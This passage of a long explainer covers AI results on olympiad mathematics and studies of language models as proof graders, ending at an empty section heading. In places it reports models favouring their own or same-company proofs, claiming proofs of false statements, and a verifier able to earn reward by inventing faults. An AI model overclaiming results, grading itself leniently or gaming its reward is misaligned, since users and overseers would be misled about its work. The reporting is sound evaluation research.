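This selection, known as best-of-n, probably helped a great deal. After a brief look at a sample of the raw attempts, one judge estimated that the models would have scored below 10%, or about 4 points, without it. The same judge noticed that some of the rejected proofs were more coherent than the selected ones but contained more factual errors, which suggests that the models were selecting for correctness to some extent.

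The table leaves out Problem 6, on which no model scored, and Problem 2, on which only Grok 4 did, averaging 0.3.

| Model | Total out of 42 | Problem 1 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| o3 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
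| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

OpenAI released GPT-5 after the contest, so when the companies made their announcements, the highest score by a public model was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13.3, which the press reported as 13. A student needed 19 points for a bronze medal. Marcus compared these results with the two scores of 35 and pointed out that none of the public models had reached bronze.

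Grok 4 did much worse than MathArena expected, partly because many of its initial attempts gave an answer with almost no explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro still cited theorems that do not exist, though less often than on the USAMO. The judges also saw fewer formatting mistakes, and models less often treated a problem as a request for a number.

### Whether the official scheme would have changed the result

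Joseph Myers and Kevin Buzzard objected to markers working without the official marking scheme. Their objection applies to MathArena as much as to the three medallists who marked for OpenAI, and it is more serious for MathArena's scores because most of Gemini's points were partial credit. Two experts who agree that a proof is incomplete can easily disagree about whether it deserves 2 points or 4.

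MathArena met Myers's condition that the model should choose which attempt to submit, without human help. Buzzard wanted one solution per problem, but MathArena marked four and averaged their scores. Averaging does not raise a model's expected score, while counting only the best of the four would have.

Gemini could have reached 35, the gold cutoff, only under an implausibly generous official scheme, though. Even if the coordinators had given it 4 more points on every problem, up to the usual maximum of 7, its average marks would have been at most 5 on Problem 1, 4 on Problem 2, 7 each on Problems 3, 4 and 5, and 4 on Problem 6, for a total of 34.

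Gemini came closer to bronze, needing 5.7 more points, or about 1.4 more on each of the four problems where it scored anything. Marking under the official scheme could conceivably have added that many points, but it could just as well have lowered Gemini's score, given how harsh that scheme was for Problem 3, Gemini's best problem. It is reasonable to conclude from MathArena's marks that no public model reached bronze, but this is less certain than the conclusion that none came near gold.

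### The gap between 13 and 35

MathArena's results are useful for judging how surprising the companies' claims were and which proofs deserved the closest reading. Gemini's low score is not evidence of a mistake in another model's proofs, which readers can check directly.

The difference is largest on Problems 1 and 2, which account for 13 of the 21.7 points between a score of 35 and Gemini's score. Problem 1 was the easiest of the six for people, yet no public model solved it in MathArena's test, and the public models scored almost nothing on Problem 2. If the companies' graders had been careless, the proofs for these two problems would have been the most likely to contain a serious gap. Outside readers examined these proofs, among others, and found them correct.

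On the other problems the gap was smaller. Epoch AI notes that Gemini solved Problem 3 in at least one of its four runs and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. MathArena's graders thought the faults there were relatively minor and expected models to correct them soon. Epoch AI also cites Google's announcement in May that its Deep Think system had solved a USAMO problem rated harder than any of the first five at the IMO. A system that could write all five proofs was therefore a smaller advance than the totals of 13 and 35 suggest.

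Part of the gap may have come from how people used the models. If the judge's estimate is right, selecting from 32 attempts raised Gemini's score from about 4 points to 13. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) claimed a gold-level result for the same public model on the day DeepMind announced its own. They had the model check and revise its proofs in a procedure they designed, without retraining it. Epoch AI cautions that they had not registered the test in advance and that nobody had verified the result independently. The claim therefore needed outside marking at least as much as OpenAI's did.

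Later tests on the 2026 IMO problems also showed large gains from changing only the software around a model. *AutoFyn Technical Report* reports that the Chinese model GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its developer's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, a system for managing long tasks. The gold threshold that year was 29. A score reported for "Gemini 2.5 Pro" or "GLM 5.2" therefore depends partly on the procedure used to run the model.

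Lenient marking could not plausibly explain a difference of more than 20 points. OpenAI's panel would have had to give full marks to proofs with holes as large as those in Gemini's, and people who read the published proofs would have found those holes. But MathArena's results don't show whether IMO coordinators would have taken off a single point, because a model that deserved 34 would have been about as far ahead of Gemini as one that deserved 35.

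### MathArena's later results

The 2025 scores soon went out of date. For some later contests, MathArena got official juries to mark the proofs, which is close to what Myers and Buzzard had wanted.

At the Putnam competition in December 2025, the organisers accepted six sets of model solutions. Graders mark all the students' scripts in a first round and re-mark the best in a second. They marked the models' solutions in the second round, using the same marking schemes as for the students. The graders knew that AI models had written these solutions, but not which model had written each one. MathArena had corrected formatting problems without changing the mathematics.

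The Chinese model DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, running in a system designed to write and check proofs, scored 86%. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, this would have placed it among the top three human contestants. The organisers of the Miklós Schweitzer competition, a Hungarian contest for university students, did not tell the jury that some entries came from models.

For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena went back to marking the proofs itself, but with more automation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview drafted the marking schemes from several reference solutions, a jury of three models proposed marks, and people then reviewed every solution. This is a somewhat weaker check than two experts marking independently, because a reviewer who sees a proposed mark may be inclined to accept it. *Beyond Benchmarks* reported these scores in May 2026:

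| Model | Percentage | Equivalent out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7 | 25.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2 | 21.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 19.7 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6 | 18.7 |

With four attempts at each problem, a model could earn 168 points, and GPT-5.5 lost about 3. OpenAI published GPT-5.5's documentation in April, after the contest, so solutions could have reached its training data. But even the lowest score in the table is more than nine times the best score in the first version of the 2025 study. MathArena warns against reading much into the ranking, since six problems are enough to follow the field's progress but too few to compare models reliably.

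Models have since done well on the IMO's problems too. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* reports that official IMO graders marked the proofs of Nvidia's Nemotron system in 2026 and gave it 30 points, one more than the gold threshold. In the AutoFyn tests, which did not use official graders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems.

Models have been slower to stop claiming proofs they do not have. MathArena now tests this directly by altering results from recent research papers so that they are false, then asking models to prove them. A model passes if it answers that the statement is false or that it cannot prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 38%, although both had scored above 95% on the USAMO. Claude Opus 4.6 passed less than 5% of the time. These rates do not carry over directly to olympiad problems, because the test uses false statements from research mathematics,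 while olympiad statements can be proved.

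## Language models as graders of olympiad proofs

MathArena used human markers because Balunovic and colleagues considered automated grading of proofs "currently insufficient". But experts are slow and expensive, and a developer training a model may need marks for thousands of proofs. Many developers therefore use language models to score finished proofs and to decide which of a model's attempts to keep. Since early 2025, several studies have compared model graders with experts. The graders have improved a lot, but most gave weak proofs too many points, especially when they had no marking scheme.

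### The grading test in the USAMO study

Petrov and colleagues had o4-mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 mark the USAMO proofs that their experts had already marked. For each problem, the models received the experts' marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of how to mark that solution. They had to award points for each item in the scheme and explain every decision.

The table gives the experts' totals out of 42, averaged over four attempts. The last three columns show how many more or fewer points each model grader gave.

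| Model that wrote the proofs | Experts' total | o4-mini | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | −0.6 | +5.8 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | +3.5 | +9.3 | +9.0 |
| o3 | 9.1 | +4.1 | +11.3 | +12.7 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | +7.9 | +13.3 | +15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | +4.4 | +17.3 | +12.9 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | +3.1 | +13.1 | +7.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | +2.6 | +8.7 | +12.3 |
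| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | +0.5 | +17.5 | +16.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | +5.9 | +22.6 | +17.6 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | +11.6 | +18.1 | +19.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | +10.2 | +18.6 | +16.2 |

The experts' totals average 4.6 points, compared with 9.4 when o4-mini is the grader, 17.5 for Claude 3.7 and 18.7 for o3-mini. In the worst case, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, more than 21 times the 0.9 the experts gave them.

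The graders often awarded points for wrong or unjustified steps. This may be partly because the example in their instructions was a perfect solution, so it didn't show a marker refusing a point.

Presentation also seems to have affected the marks. o3-mini gave its highest total to QwQ, which the experts ranked near the bottom. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ's simple attempts were easier for a model to follow, and that Grok 3 and Flash Thinking lost marks because their answers were chaotic or contained several solutions.

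o4-mini came much closer to the experts, but it favoured models from OpenAI, the company that made it. On average it gave the four OpenAI models 8.5 points more than the experts did, and the other seven only 2.8 more. Petrov and colleagues put the bias at 41.3% and concluded that o4-mini could not be the only grader.

### How to measure a grader's errors

Later studies use several measures to compare a grader with experts. Suppose that experts give three proofs 0, 1 and 7 points, and a model gives them 3, 2 and 7:

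- **Average error** is the mean size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Here the differences are 3, 1 and 0, so the average error is about 1.3 points.
- **Bias** is the mean difference with its sign. It is also 1.3 here, because every error was too generous. A grader that is too harsh as often as it is too lenient could have a large average error and no bias.
- **Agreement within one point** is the share of proofs on which the two marks differ by at most 1. Here it is two thirds.
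- **Weighted kappa** compares the average squared difference with the average for marks paired at random. The squared differences here are 9, 1 and 0, with an average of 3.33. Pairing each of the experts' marks with each of the model's gives an average of 16. Kappa is 1 − 3.33/16, or about 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Correlation, another common measure, can be misleading because a grader that scores every proof two points higher than the experts do would still correlate perfectly with them.

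If a grader only accepts or rejects proofs, the most important figure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong proofs that it accepts. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests for favouritism by comparing a model's false-positive rate on its own proofs with its rate on other models' proofs. A model that rejects a proof in this test must also identify the first error.

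Even a grader with a low false-positive rate can accept more wrong proofs than correct ones if most of the proofs it grades are wrong. Suppose a model writes 2,000 proofs, of which 100 (5%) are correct. A grader that accepts 95% of the correct proofs and 20% of the wrong ones will accept 95 correct proofs and 380 wrong ones, so only a fifth of the accepted proofs are correct.

If half of the 2,000 proofs were correct, the same grader would accept 950 correct proofs and 200 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted proofs would be correct. It would judge 87.5% of all the proofs correctly. The grader's error rates are the same in both cases, but a proof it accepts is much less likely to be correct when correct proofs are rare, and they were very rare in the first round of the USAMO study.

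### Why partial credit is hard

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader on two sets of proofs. The first set contained one solution by Gemini to each of 90 hard problems from the 2017 to 2023 IMO shortlists, the lists of candidate problems for each contest. Human evaluators marked the location and type of every error. They used a four-point scale because they expected to disagree too often on the full scale from 0 to 7.

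The second set had 385 solutions by twelve models, taken from MathArena's 2025 USAMO and IMO tests. Mahdavi and colleagues kept only about one in seven of the solutions that had earned 0, because there were so many of them.

Given only the problem and the proof, Gemini had an average error of 2.3 points on the MathArena set. Giving every proof the average mark would have produced an average error of about 1.9. Gemini was within one point of the experts on 32% of the proofs, compared with 56% if it had always given the most common mark.

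Yet Gemini was good at telling complete proofs from incomplete ones. Most of its error came from giving too many points to proofs worth 0 to 4. It almost never gave less than 3, even to proofs that made no progress. The error would have been even larger on the full MathArena collection, where zeros are much more common.

Mahdavi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires. A grader can reject a proof by finding one fatal error, but to award 2 points it must judge how far an unfinished argument has progressed along a route to a solution. A model that cannot finish the argument itself has little basis for that judgment.

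They also point out that the choice between 6 and 7 can depend on taste and on the design of the marking scheme. OpenAI's and DeepMind's gold-level scores depended on this choice. A model grader could therefore help find a serious hole in one of their proofs, but its grade of 7 rather than 6 would be weak evidence that a proof deserved full marks.

### Reference solutions and marking schemes

Mahdavi and colleagues reduced the over-marking with a five-step procedure called Ref-Grader. The model first groups known human solutions by method and finds the group closest to the proof being graded. It then breaks the matching solution into its main ideas, divides 7 points among them, and grades the proof against the resulting scheme.

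This procedure lowered the average error on the MathArena set from 2.3 points to 1.5, and the best variant lowered it to 1.3. Weighted kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.73. A shorter version that supplied a similar solution but no marking scheme left the error almost unchanged at 2.3. On the shortlist problems, the reference solution alone reduced the error from 1.8 to 1.6, and the full procedure reduced it to 1.3.

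A larger test, reported in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), gave a similar result. It used 145 problems from six competitions, including the IMO and the USAMO. Three models each wrote a proof for every problem, producing a dataset of 435 proofs called ProofBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the marking schemes, and five experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. The experts then marked the proofs, using the schemes as guidance so that they could credit unexpected methods. When two experts marked the same proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

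Ma and colleagues tested six models as graders, giving them different combinations of materials. The table compares graders that saw only the problem and the proof with graders that also had the experts' marking scheme. A positive bias means the grader gave too many points.

| Grader | Average error without scheme | Average error with scheme | Bias without scheme | Bias with scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
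| o3 | 1.68 | 1.07 | +0.92 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.02 | +1.03 | −0.18 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.23 | +1.57 | +0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.14 | +1.50 | +0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 2.84 | 1.30 | +2.58 | +0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 1.83 | +2.61 | +1.00 |

Without a marking scheme, all six graders marked too generously. Providing one cut the size of this bias by more than half for every grader. GPT-4o, the weakest, still gave 1 point too many on average, while o3 and GPT-5 became slightly too harsh. A reference solution alone helped less. Providing both lowered o3's error to 0.96 but made the other five graders less accurate than with the scheme alone.

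Without either aid, o3 over-scored the worst proofs the most, giving those worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. It scored the best proofs slightly too low. A marking scheme seems to help because it shows the grader how much of the work each step represents.

Ma and colleagues then replaced the experts' marking schemes with ones a model had written for the same problems. This made the grader less accurate, even though the experts had not followed their own schemes strictly. A model grading the companies' IMO proofs would have the same handicap, because it could not use the coordinators' schemes.

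When MathArena used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 as a jury for the 2026 USAMO, small problems in the wording of the marking scheme caused grading errors. *Beyond Benchmarks* names this as a major source of disagreement between the models' marks and the human reviewers' marks.

Ma and colleagues' best grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with a marking scheme and a reference solution and takes the median mark. Its average error was 0.93 points, and its mistakes were too harsh about as often as too lenient. It sometimes gave credit to a proof for following the outline of the scheme or using sophisticated methods when the proof's central claim was false. At other times it deducted points twice for one flaw or required justification for a trivial step.

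ProofGrader was also good at choosing among proofs. For each of 29 problems from 2025, o3 wrote 16 proofs, which human experts marked. The proofs ProofGrader picked averaged 4.14 points, while the best proof for each problem averaged 4.62. Graders that could only mark a proof correct or incorrect picked proofs averaging 2.48. ProofGrader also did better than a knockout tournament like the one in MathArena's IMO test.

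### Pass-or-fail marking

When graders only have to decide whether a proof is correct, the best models come close to human accuracy. The dataset in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains over 5,000 proofs written by models, of which human judges accepted 43%, according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025). On a subset used to test graders, accuracy was as follows:

| Grader | One verdict | Majority of five verdicts |
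|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 90.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 82.6% |

The margin of error is about 4 points for most of the models, so the test cannot distinguish GPT-5 from the human judges. As in the earlier example, a grader that is right 87.5% of the time on a balanced set can still approve four wrong proofs for every correct one if correct proofs are rare.

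Checking a proof is much harder than checking a final answer. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong's team at DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro check 800 short answers against the known ones. It accepted 1 of the 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of the 525 correct ones.

For proofs, the team built a grader from the same model and gave it a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its marks correlated well with the experts', but the team did not consider it a perfect substitute and used expert marks for its main results. The team also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-marked proofs for testing other graders. The proofs fall into four roughly equal groups: correct (7 points), almost correct (6), partly correct (1) and incorrect (0). The many almost correct proofs make the set harder to grade than one with only correct and incorrect proofs.

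*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.93 between this DeepMind grader's scores and human judgments, but warns that the grader can be less accurate on proofs written by AI. IMO medallists and other experts marked two full runs of the paper's system without seeing the grader's scores, and their marks were very consistent with the grader's. The paper suggests treating any large gap between human and grader marks as a possible sign that a system is producing incorrect proofs that the grader scores highly.

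### The strongest graders in 2026

The gap on partial credit remains in more recent models. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models on 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems. They started with correct solutions and planted errors that should lose a chosen number of points, rather than collecting models' failed attempts. This let them tell which kinds of error a grader missed, though planted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally.

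Two experts marked every solution. Their weighted kappa was 0.76, higher than that of any model in the test, but they gave the same mark on only 58% of the solutions and were within a point on 85%. Experts should agree more often on complete proofs than on these deliberately damaged ones. Still, two competent markers often differ by a point when a proof has a flaw.

Ospanov and colleagues also developed a grader called MABGrader. For each possible mark from 0 to 7, a model writes an argument that the proof deserves that mark. The model then rates how fair each argument is, returning most often to the marks that look promising or that it has tested least. MABGrader's weighted kappa was 26.4% higher than ProofGrader's, and its error was 14% lower.

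*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that, for pass-or-fail marking, the best cheap models with published weights agreed with human verdicts as well as leading commercial models did, at 1 to 10% of the cost. When several verdicts were combined, requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority made accepted proofs more likely to be correct, but it also meant that fewer of the correct proofs were accepted.

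### Repeated checks and self-marking

The benefit of a unanimous vote depends on whether the grader's mistakes vary from one check to the next. In the example with 2,000 proofs, suppose the grader checks every proof five times and accepts it only if it passes each time. If its mistakes are independent, about 77 of the 100 correct proofs pass and fewer than one of the wrong ones do, so nearly every accepted proof is correct.

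Now suppose 100 of the wrong proofs contain an error that the grader never detects. Those 100 pass all five checks, so only about 44% of the accepted proofs are correct. More checks with the same grader would not remove any of them.

The studies suggest that grading a proof several times helps a little, at least when the grader assigns points. Taking the median of five runs lowered o3's error on ProofBench from 0.98 to 0.93. Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from averaging, except in one version of their procedure. Averaging doesn't correct an error that the grader repeats on every run, such as giving a bad proof 3 points.

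A model's blind spots are especially likely to matter when it grades its own proofs, because whatever led it to write a false step may also lead it to accept that step. On ProofBench, the three models that wrote the proofs each graded their own less accurately than the others'. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many but was almost unbiased on o3's, while o3 was slightly too harsh on its own. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant*, the Open Proof Corpus study also found that models were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs.

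### Huang and Yang's pipeline

Huang and Yang used self-marking to produce their gold-level claim for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an expanded version of their paper from October 2025, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reported the same result with Grok 4 and GPT-5. A single model does all the work:

1. It writes a solution, under instructions to be rigorous and to admit if it has only a partial result.
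2. It reviews and improves the solution. Gemini usually used up its reasoning allowance on the first draft, so this step gives it more room to think.
3. Acting as a grader, it goes through the solution line by line and lists the problems. It classes each as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete.
4. It can review this list and remove any mistaken complaints.
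5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.

The pipeline accepts a solution only after it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious problems keep appearing. Huang and Yang ran the whole process repeatedly until it produced a solution, but do not say how many times.

The grader has neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme, the same conditions under which Gemini gave weak proofs too many marks in the other studies. But its task is to find faults, which models do better than awarding partial credit, and a false alarm creates only some extra work. Huang and Yang had the impression that it seldom missed a critical error and sometimes objected to steps that mathematicians would accept, but they did not measure how often either happened.

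The paper does not name anyone outside the project who marked the IMO proofs. Its main evidence is the proofs, which it prints in full so readers can check them. In Gemini's solution to Problem 1, for instance, the argument that k = 2 is impossible includes the easily missed case of a non-sunny line through only two of the six points.

Huang and Yang give the score as about 85.7%, which is 36 points out of 42. Five complete solutions and no points on the sixth problem would total 35, or 83.3%, and they do not explain the extra point.

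Huang and Yang's output for Problem 6 would have been a useful test of the grader. Gemini claimed that the obvious arrangement of 4048 tiles was the best possible. Its proof wrongly assumed that every tile lies either wholly to the left or wholly to the right of the uncovered squares in its rows, but a tile can be to the left of one row's uncovered square and to the right of another's. They discuss this error but do not say whether the proof passed the five checks.

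#### Hints and outside tests

In the first two versions of the paper, Huang and Yang told the model to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. They argue that such general hints only shortened the search, and they later obtained solutions to both problems without them, using more computation.

The hint to use induction on Problem 1 revealed more than the researchers suggest. The standard solution is an induction that reduces each triangle of points to a smaller one, so the hint gave the model the overall strategy. The five solutions claimed on the day of DeepMind's announcement therefore involved human help. The later solutions did not, but by then other people's solutions were public, and the researchers knew which approaches worked.

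MathArena, an outside group, later ran the pipeline's published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students held after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7%.

The pipeline did less well in a test by DeepMind, whose experts marked its answers to 30 hard olympiad problems, including 18 that had never appeared in a contest. According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, the pipeline scored 24.8%, compared with 17.6% for Gemini alone and 65.7% for the model behind DeepMind's own IMO result. On the 18 new problems, the pipeline raised Gemini's score only from 15.9% to 17.5%. DeepMind had an interest in its own model doing better, and its experts may have run the pipeline fewer times than Huang and Yang did. But if the checks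 reliably turned failed attempts into proofs, the gain on new problems should have been larger.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek trained a model, which it calls the verifier, specifically to check proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). The team began with 17,503 competition problems from the Art of Problem Solving website. Mathematical experts scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The team then trained the verifier to write a critique of each proof and predict the experts' score. The reward for the prediction was 1 minus the size of its error, so predicting 0.5 for a proof the experts had scored 0 earned half the full reward.

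The verifier could still earn the full reward on a proof that deserved 0 by predicting 0 and inventing a fault. Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the faults in a critique were real and justified the score. Multiplying the reward by this model's rating raised the average rating of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96. Because the model's ratings were part of the reward, they are not an independent measure of the improvement. The verifier's score predictions were as accurate as before.

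The team used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and assesses them. Before this training, the proof-writing model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. In the new training, the proof counted for 76% of the reward and the honesty and accuracy of the self-assessment for the other 24%. When the model could not solve a problem, it received a higher reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success.

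For each 2025 IMO problem, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs, using critiques that had found faults, for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

Passing all 64 checks is a demanding test for errors that the model sometimes detects. If the checks are independent and the model has a 10% chance of detecting an error on each one, a flawed proof has only about a 0.1% chance of passing them all. With a 1% chance of detection, the proof passes 53% of the time, and if the model never detects the error, the proof always passes. The search also favours proofs that the model accepts, so any flawed proof that survives is likely to contain an error the model cannot detect.

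People therefore still had to mark the final proofs. Shao and colleagues report that "mathematical experts" assessed the highest-scoring proofs and judged Problems 1 to 5 fully solved. This gave a score of 35 points (83.3%), the same as OpenAI's and DeepMind's. They do not name the experts or say how many read each proof, and they do not claim that the IMO took part. The marking was similar to OpenAI's, but with even less information about the panel.

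DeepSeek also published its result four months after the contest, when solutions were available on the website that had supplied its training problems. The model's training data may have included some of those solutions. But DeepSeek released the model, so outsiders can run it on new problems and have their own experts mark the proofs.

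## How the answers were produced, which no grader checked

A marker can judge the mathematics in a finished proof but cannot tell how the company obtained it. A model's score can depend on conditions that the proof does not show, including the computing power used, the number of attempts run at once, who chose the attempt to submit, the prompts and hints, any human help, and any failures the company did not report. Dolinar had said that the IMO could not validate companies' methods, so nearly everything known about these conditions in 2025 comes from OpenAI and DeepMind.

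### Time and computing power

Both companies said they kept to the students' time limit. According to Luong and Lockhart, DeepMind's systems needed two to three days of computation in 2024.

The time limit restricts a student much more than it restricts a model, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. For example, a thousand copies working for four and a half hours would do 4,500 hours of work, which would take one copy more than six months. Neither company gave the actual number of copies.

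In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown said that the team had scaled up "parallel compute" and that the system had a multi-agent component, meaning that several copies of a model work on a task together. He said the team would probably not be able to say much about the exact techniques. DeepMind's model similarly used "parallel thinking", which Luong and Lockhart describe as exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before giving a final answer. They do not say how many solutions the model explored or how much the computing cost.

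Hsu mentioned that OpenAI had used a lot of computing power on Problem 6, but the model answered that it had no solution. She didn't explain who decided how much to use on each problem. Students have to divide their time between three problems, and can miss a medal if they misjudge this. The system did the same job if it divided up its own computing power, but it had help if researchers gave it more when they saw it struggling.

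### Prompts, hints and human help

Luong and Lockhart disclosed that they gave Gemini "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems" and that its instructions included general hints on approaching IMO problems. They published neither the corpus nor the hints.

"Access" could mean that DeepMind used the collection for training, much as students spend years reading past solutions. It could also mean that the model was able to consult the collection while it worked on the 2025 problems, which would be like bringing a book into the exam, something the IMO forbids. The first reading is slightly more likely because the sentence comes straight after a description of the model's training.

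A hint to try small cases first gives a model no unusual advantage, since any coach tells students the same thing. But telling it to use induction on Problem 1, as Huang and Yang did at first, reveals much of the solution. DeepMind's phrase "general hints" suggests advice of the first kind, and readers could easily check this if the company published the text.

OpenAI said less about its prompts but was clearer about reference material. Brown said that the model had trained on high-quality mathematical data the team collected and curated, but that it used no tools and retrieved no documents during the contest. Wei said the model read the official problem statements. Neither said what other instructions it received.

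Neither company reported any human help during the contest. Wei claimed that OpenAI's model worked under the students' rules, and Luong and Lockhart described a model working "end-to-end in natural language". Both descriptions imply that there was no human help, but they are broad, and neither company provided a log of what its staff did between receiving the problems and submitting the proofs. Wei read OpenAI's proofs before the graders did, and he has not said what he would have done if he had found a mistake.

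### Tao's argument about format

Terence Tao, himself an IMO gold medallist, argued on the social network Mastodon that it is misleading to treat the ability of an AI system as a single quantity. A task may be within a system's reach or far outside it, depending on the resources it gets and on how people report its results. He asked readers to imagine a national team of six students whose leader could change the format of the IMO:

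- The students get several days for each problem. Or they get the usual four and a half hours, but inside a machine that speeds up time so that months or years pass for them.
- The leader rewrites the problems in a form the students find easier.
- The students may use calculators, algebra software, proof checkers, textbooks or the internet.
- All six work on the same problem together and tell each other about partial progress and dead ends.
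- The leader suggests promising approaches and steps in when a student spends too long on a bad one.
- Each student writes a solution, and the leader submits only the best.
- If nobody has a satisfactory solution, the team withdraws and nobody ever learns that it took part.

Students still write the solutions in every version, but Tao thought that some of these formats could let students who might not always reach bronze in a normal exam reach gold reliably. He therefore warned against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, unless someone other than the competing teams had chosen the test conditions. He also declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest, and said his remarks were not about any particular result.

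Several of his changes occurred in 2025. ByteDance's system had days to work on some problems, and people rewrote them in Lean for it. Parallel copies of a model that share results resemble the six students working together, and running many copies within a time limit has much the same effect as the time machine.

Choosing the best of several attempts can raise a score sharply without any improvement in mathematical ability. Suppose that each student on a team of six has a 50% chance of solving each of the first five problems, and that all attempts are independent. One student has about a 3% chance of solving all five (0.5⁵). If all six students write solutions separately, the chance that at least one of them solves a given problem is 98.4% (1 − 0.5⁶). A leader who can always recognise a correct solution then has a 92% chance of submitting correct solutions to all five (0.984⁵).

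If the proofs are as good as Huang and Yang claim, their results closely fit Tao's prediction. The three public models they used had all scored below bronze level when each chose the best of its 32 attempts. With a different procedure and no further training, each reportedly solved five problems.

But a better format only helps a contestant who has some chance of success. Students who could never solve a problem on their own would still fail with six attempts each and a perfect judge to choose among the attempts. The conditions that OpenAI and DeepMind left out could explain part of the gap between their models and the public ones, but they could not have produced five correct proofs from a model with no chance of writing one.

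### Riehl's argument about selection

In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl said that comparing AI models directly with the students was not entirely fair, because models often use best-of-n selection, one of the items on Tao's list. She compared this to several students who work separately, then meet and submit only the best solution. Human contestants would probably score higher too if the IMO let them do this.

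Riehl was writing about AI models in general, and neither company has said that it used best-of-n in the strict sense. Combining several solutions, as DeepMind describes, goes further than picking one, since one attempt might supply the half of a proof that another is missing. OpenAI's multi-agent method could do either of these or something else. Riehl's comparison applies to all these methods, because in each case several lines of work produce one submission.

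Whether this is an unfair advantage depends partly on who selects the solutions. In the six-student example, the leader's judgment mattered as much as the extra attempts. If the leader had picked a solution at random for each problem, the chance of submitting five correct ones would have fallen back to 3%. Myers had argued before the contest that such judgment is part of solving a problem, so people who choose among a model's attempts do some of its work. When a model selects among its own attempts without help, the selection is part of the system's ability. Someone who gives the system a problem gets back one proof and has no reason to care how many drafts it discarded.

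Riehl's objection still holds against a different claim, that a model did what a gold medallist does under the same conditions. A gold medallist is one person with one line of thought and four and a half hours. A system that makes many parallel attempts is more like a large team with an excellent captain, and it would be fairer to compare its score with what such a team could achieve. The companies' wording often invited comparison with an individual. Wei wrote of "the same rules as human contestants", which is true of the time limit and the ban on tools but not of the number of contestants.

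To judge OpenAI's or DeepMind's claim, readers need to know how many attempts the system made and how the final answers were chosen from them. Neither company published this information, though DeepSeek did for its own score of 35.

### Failures that nobody reports

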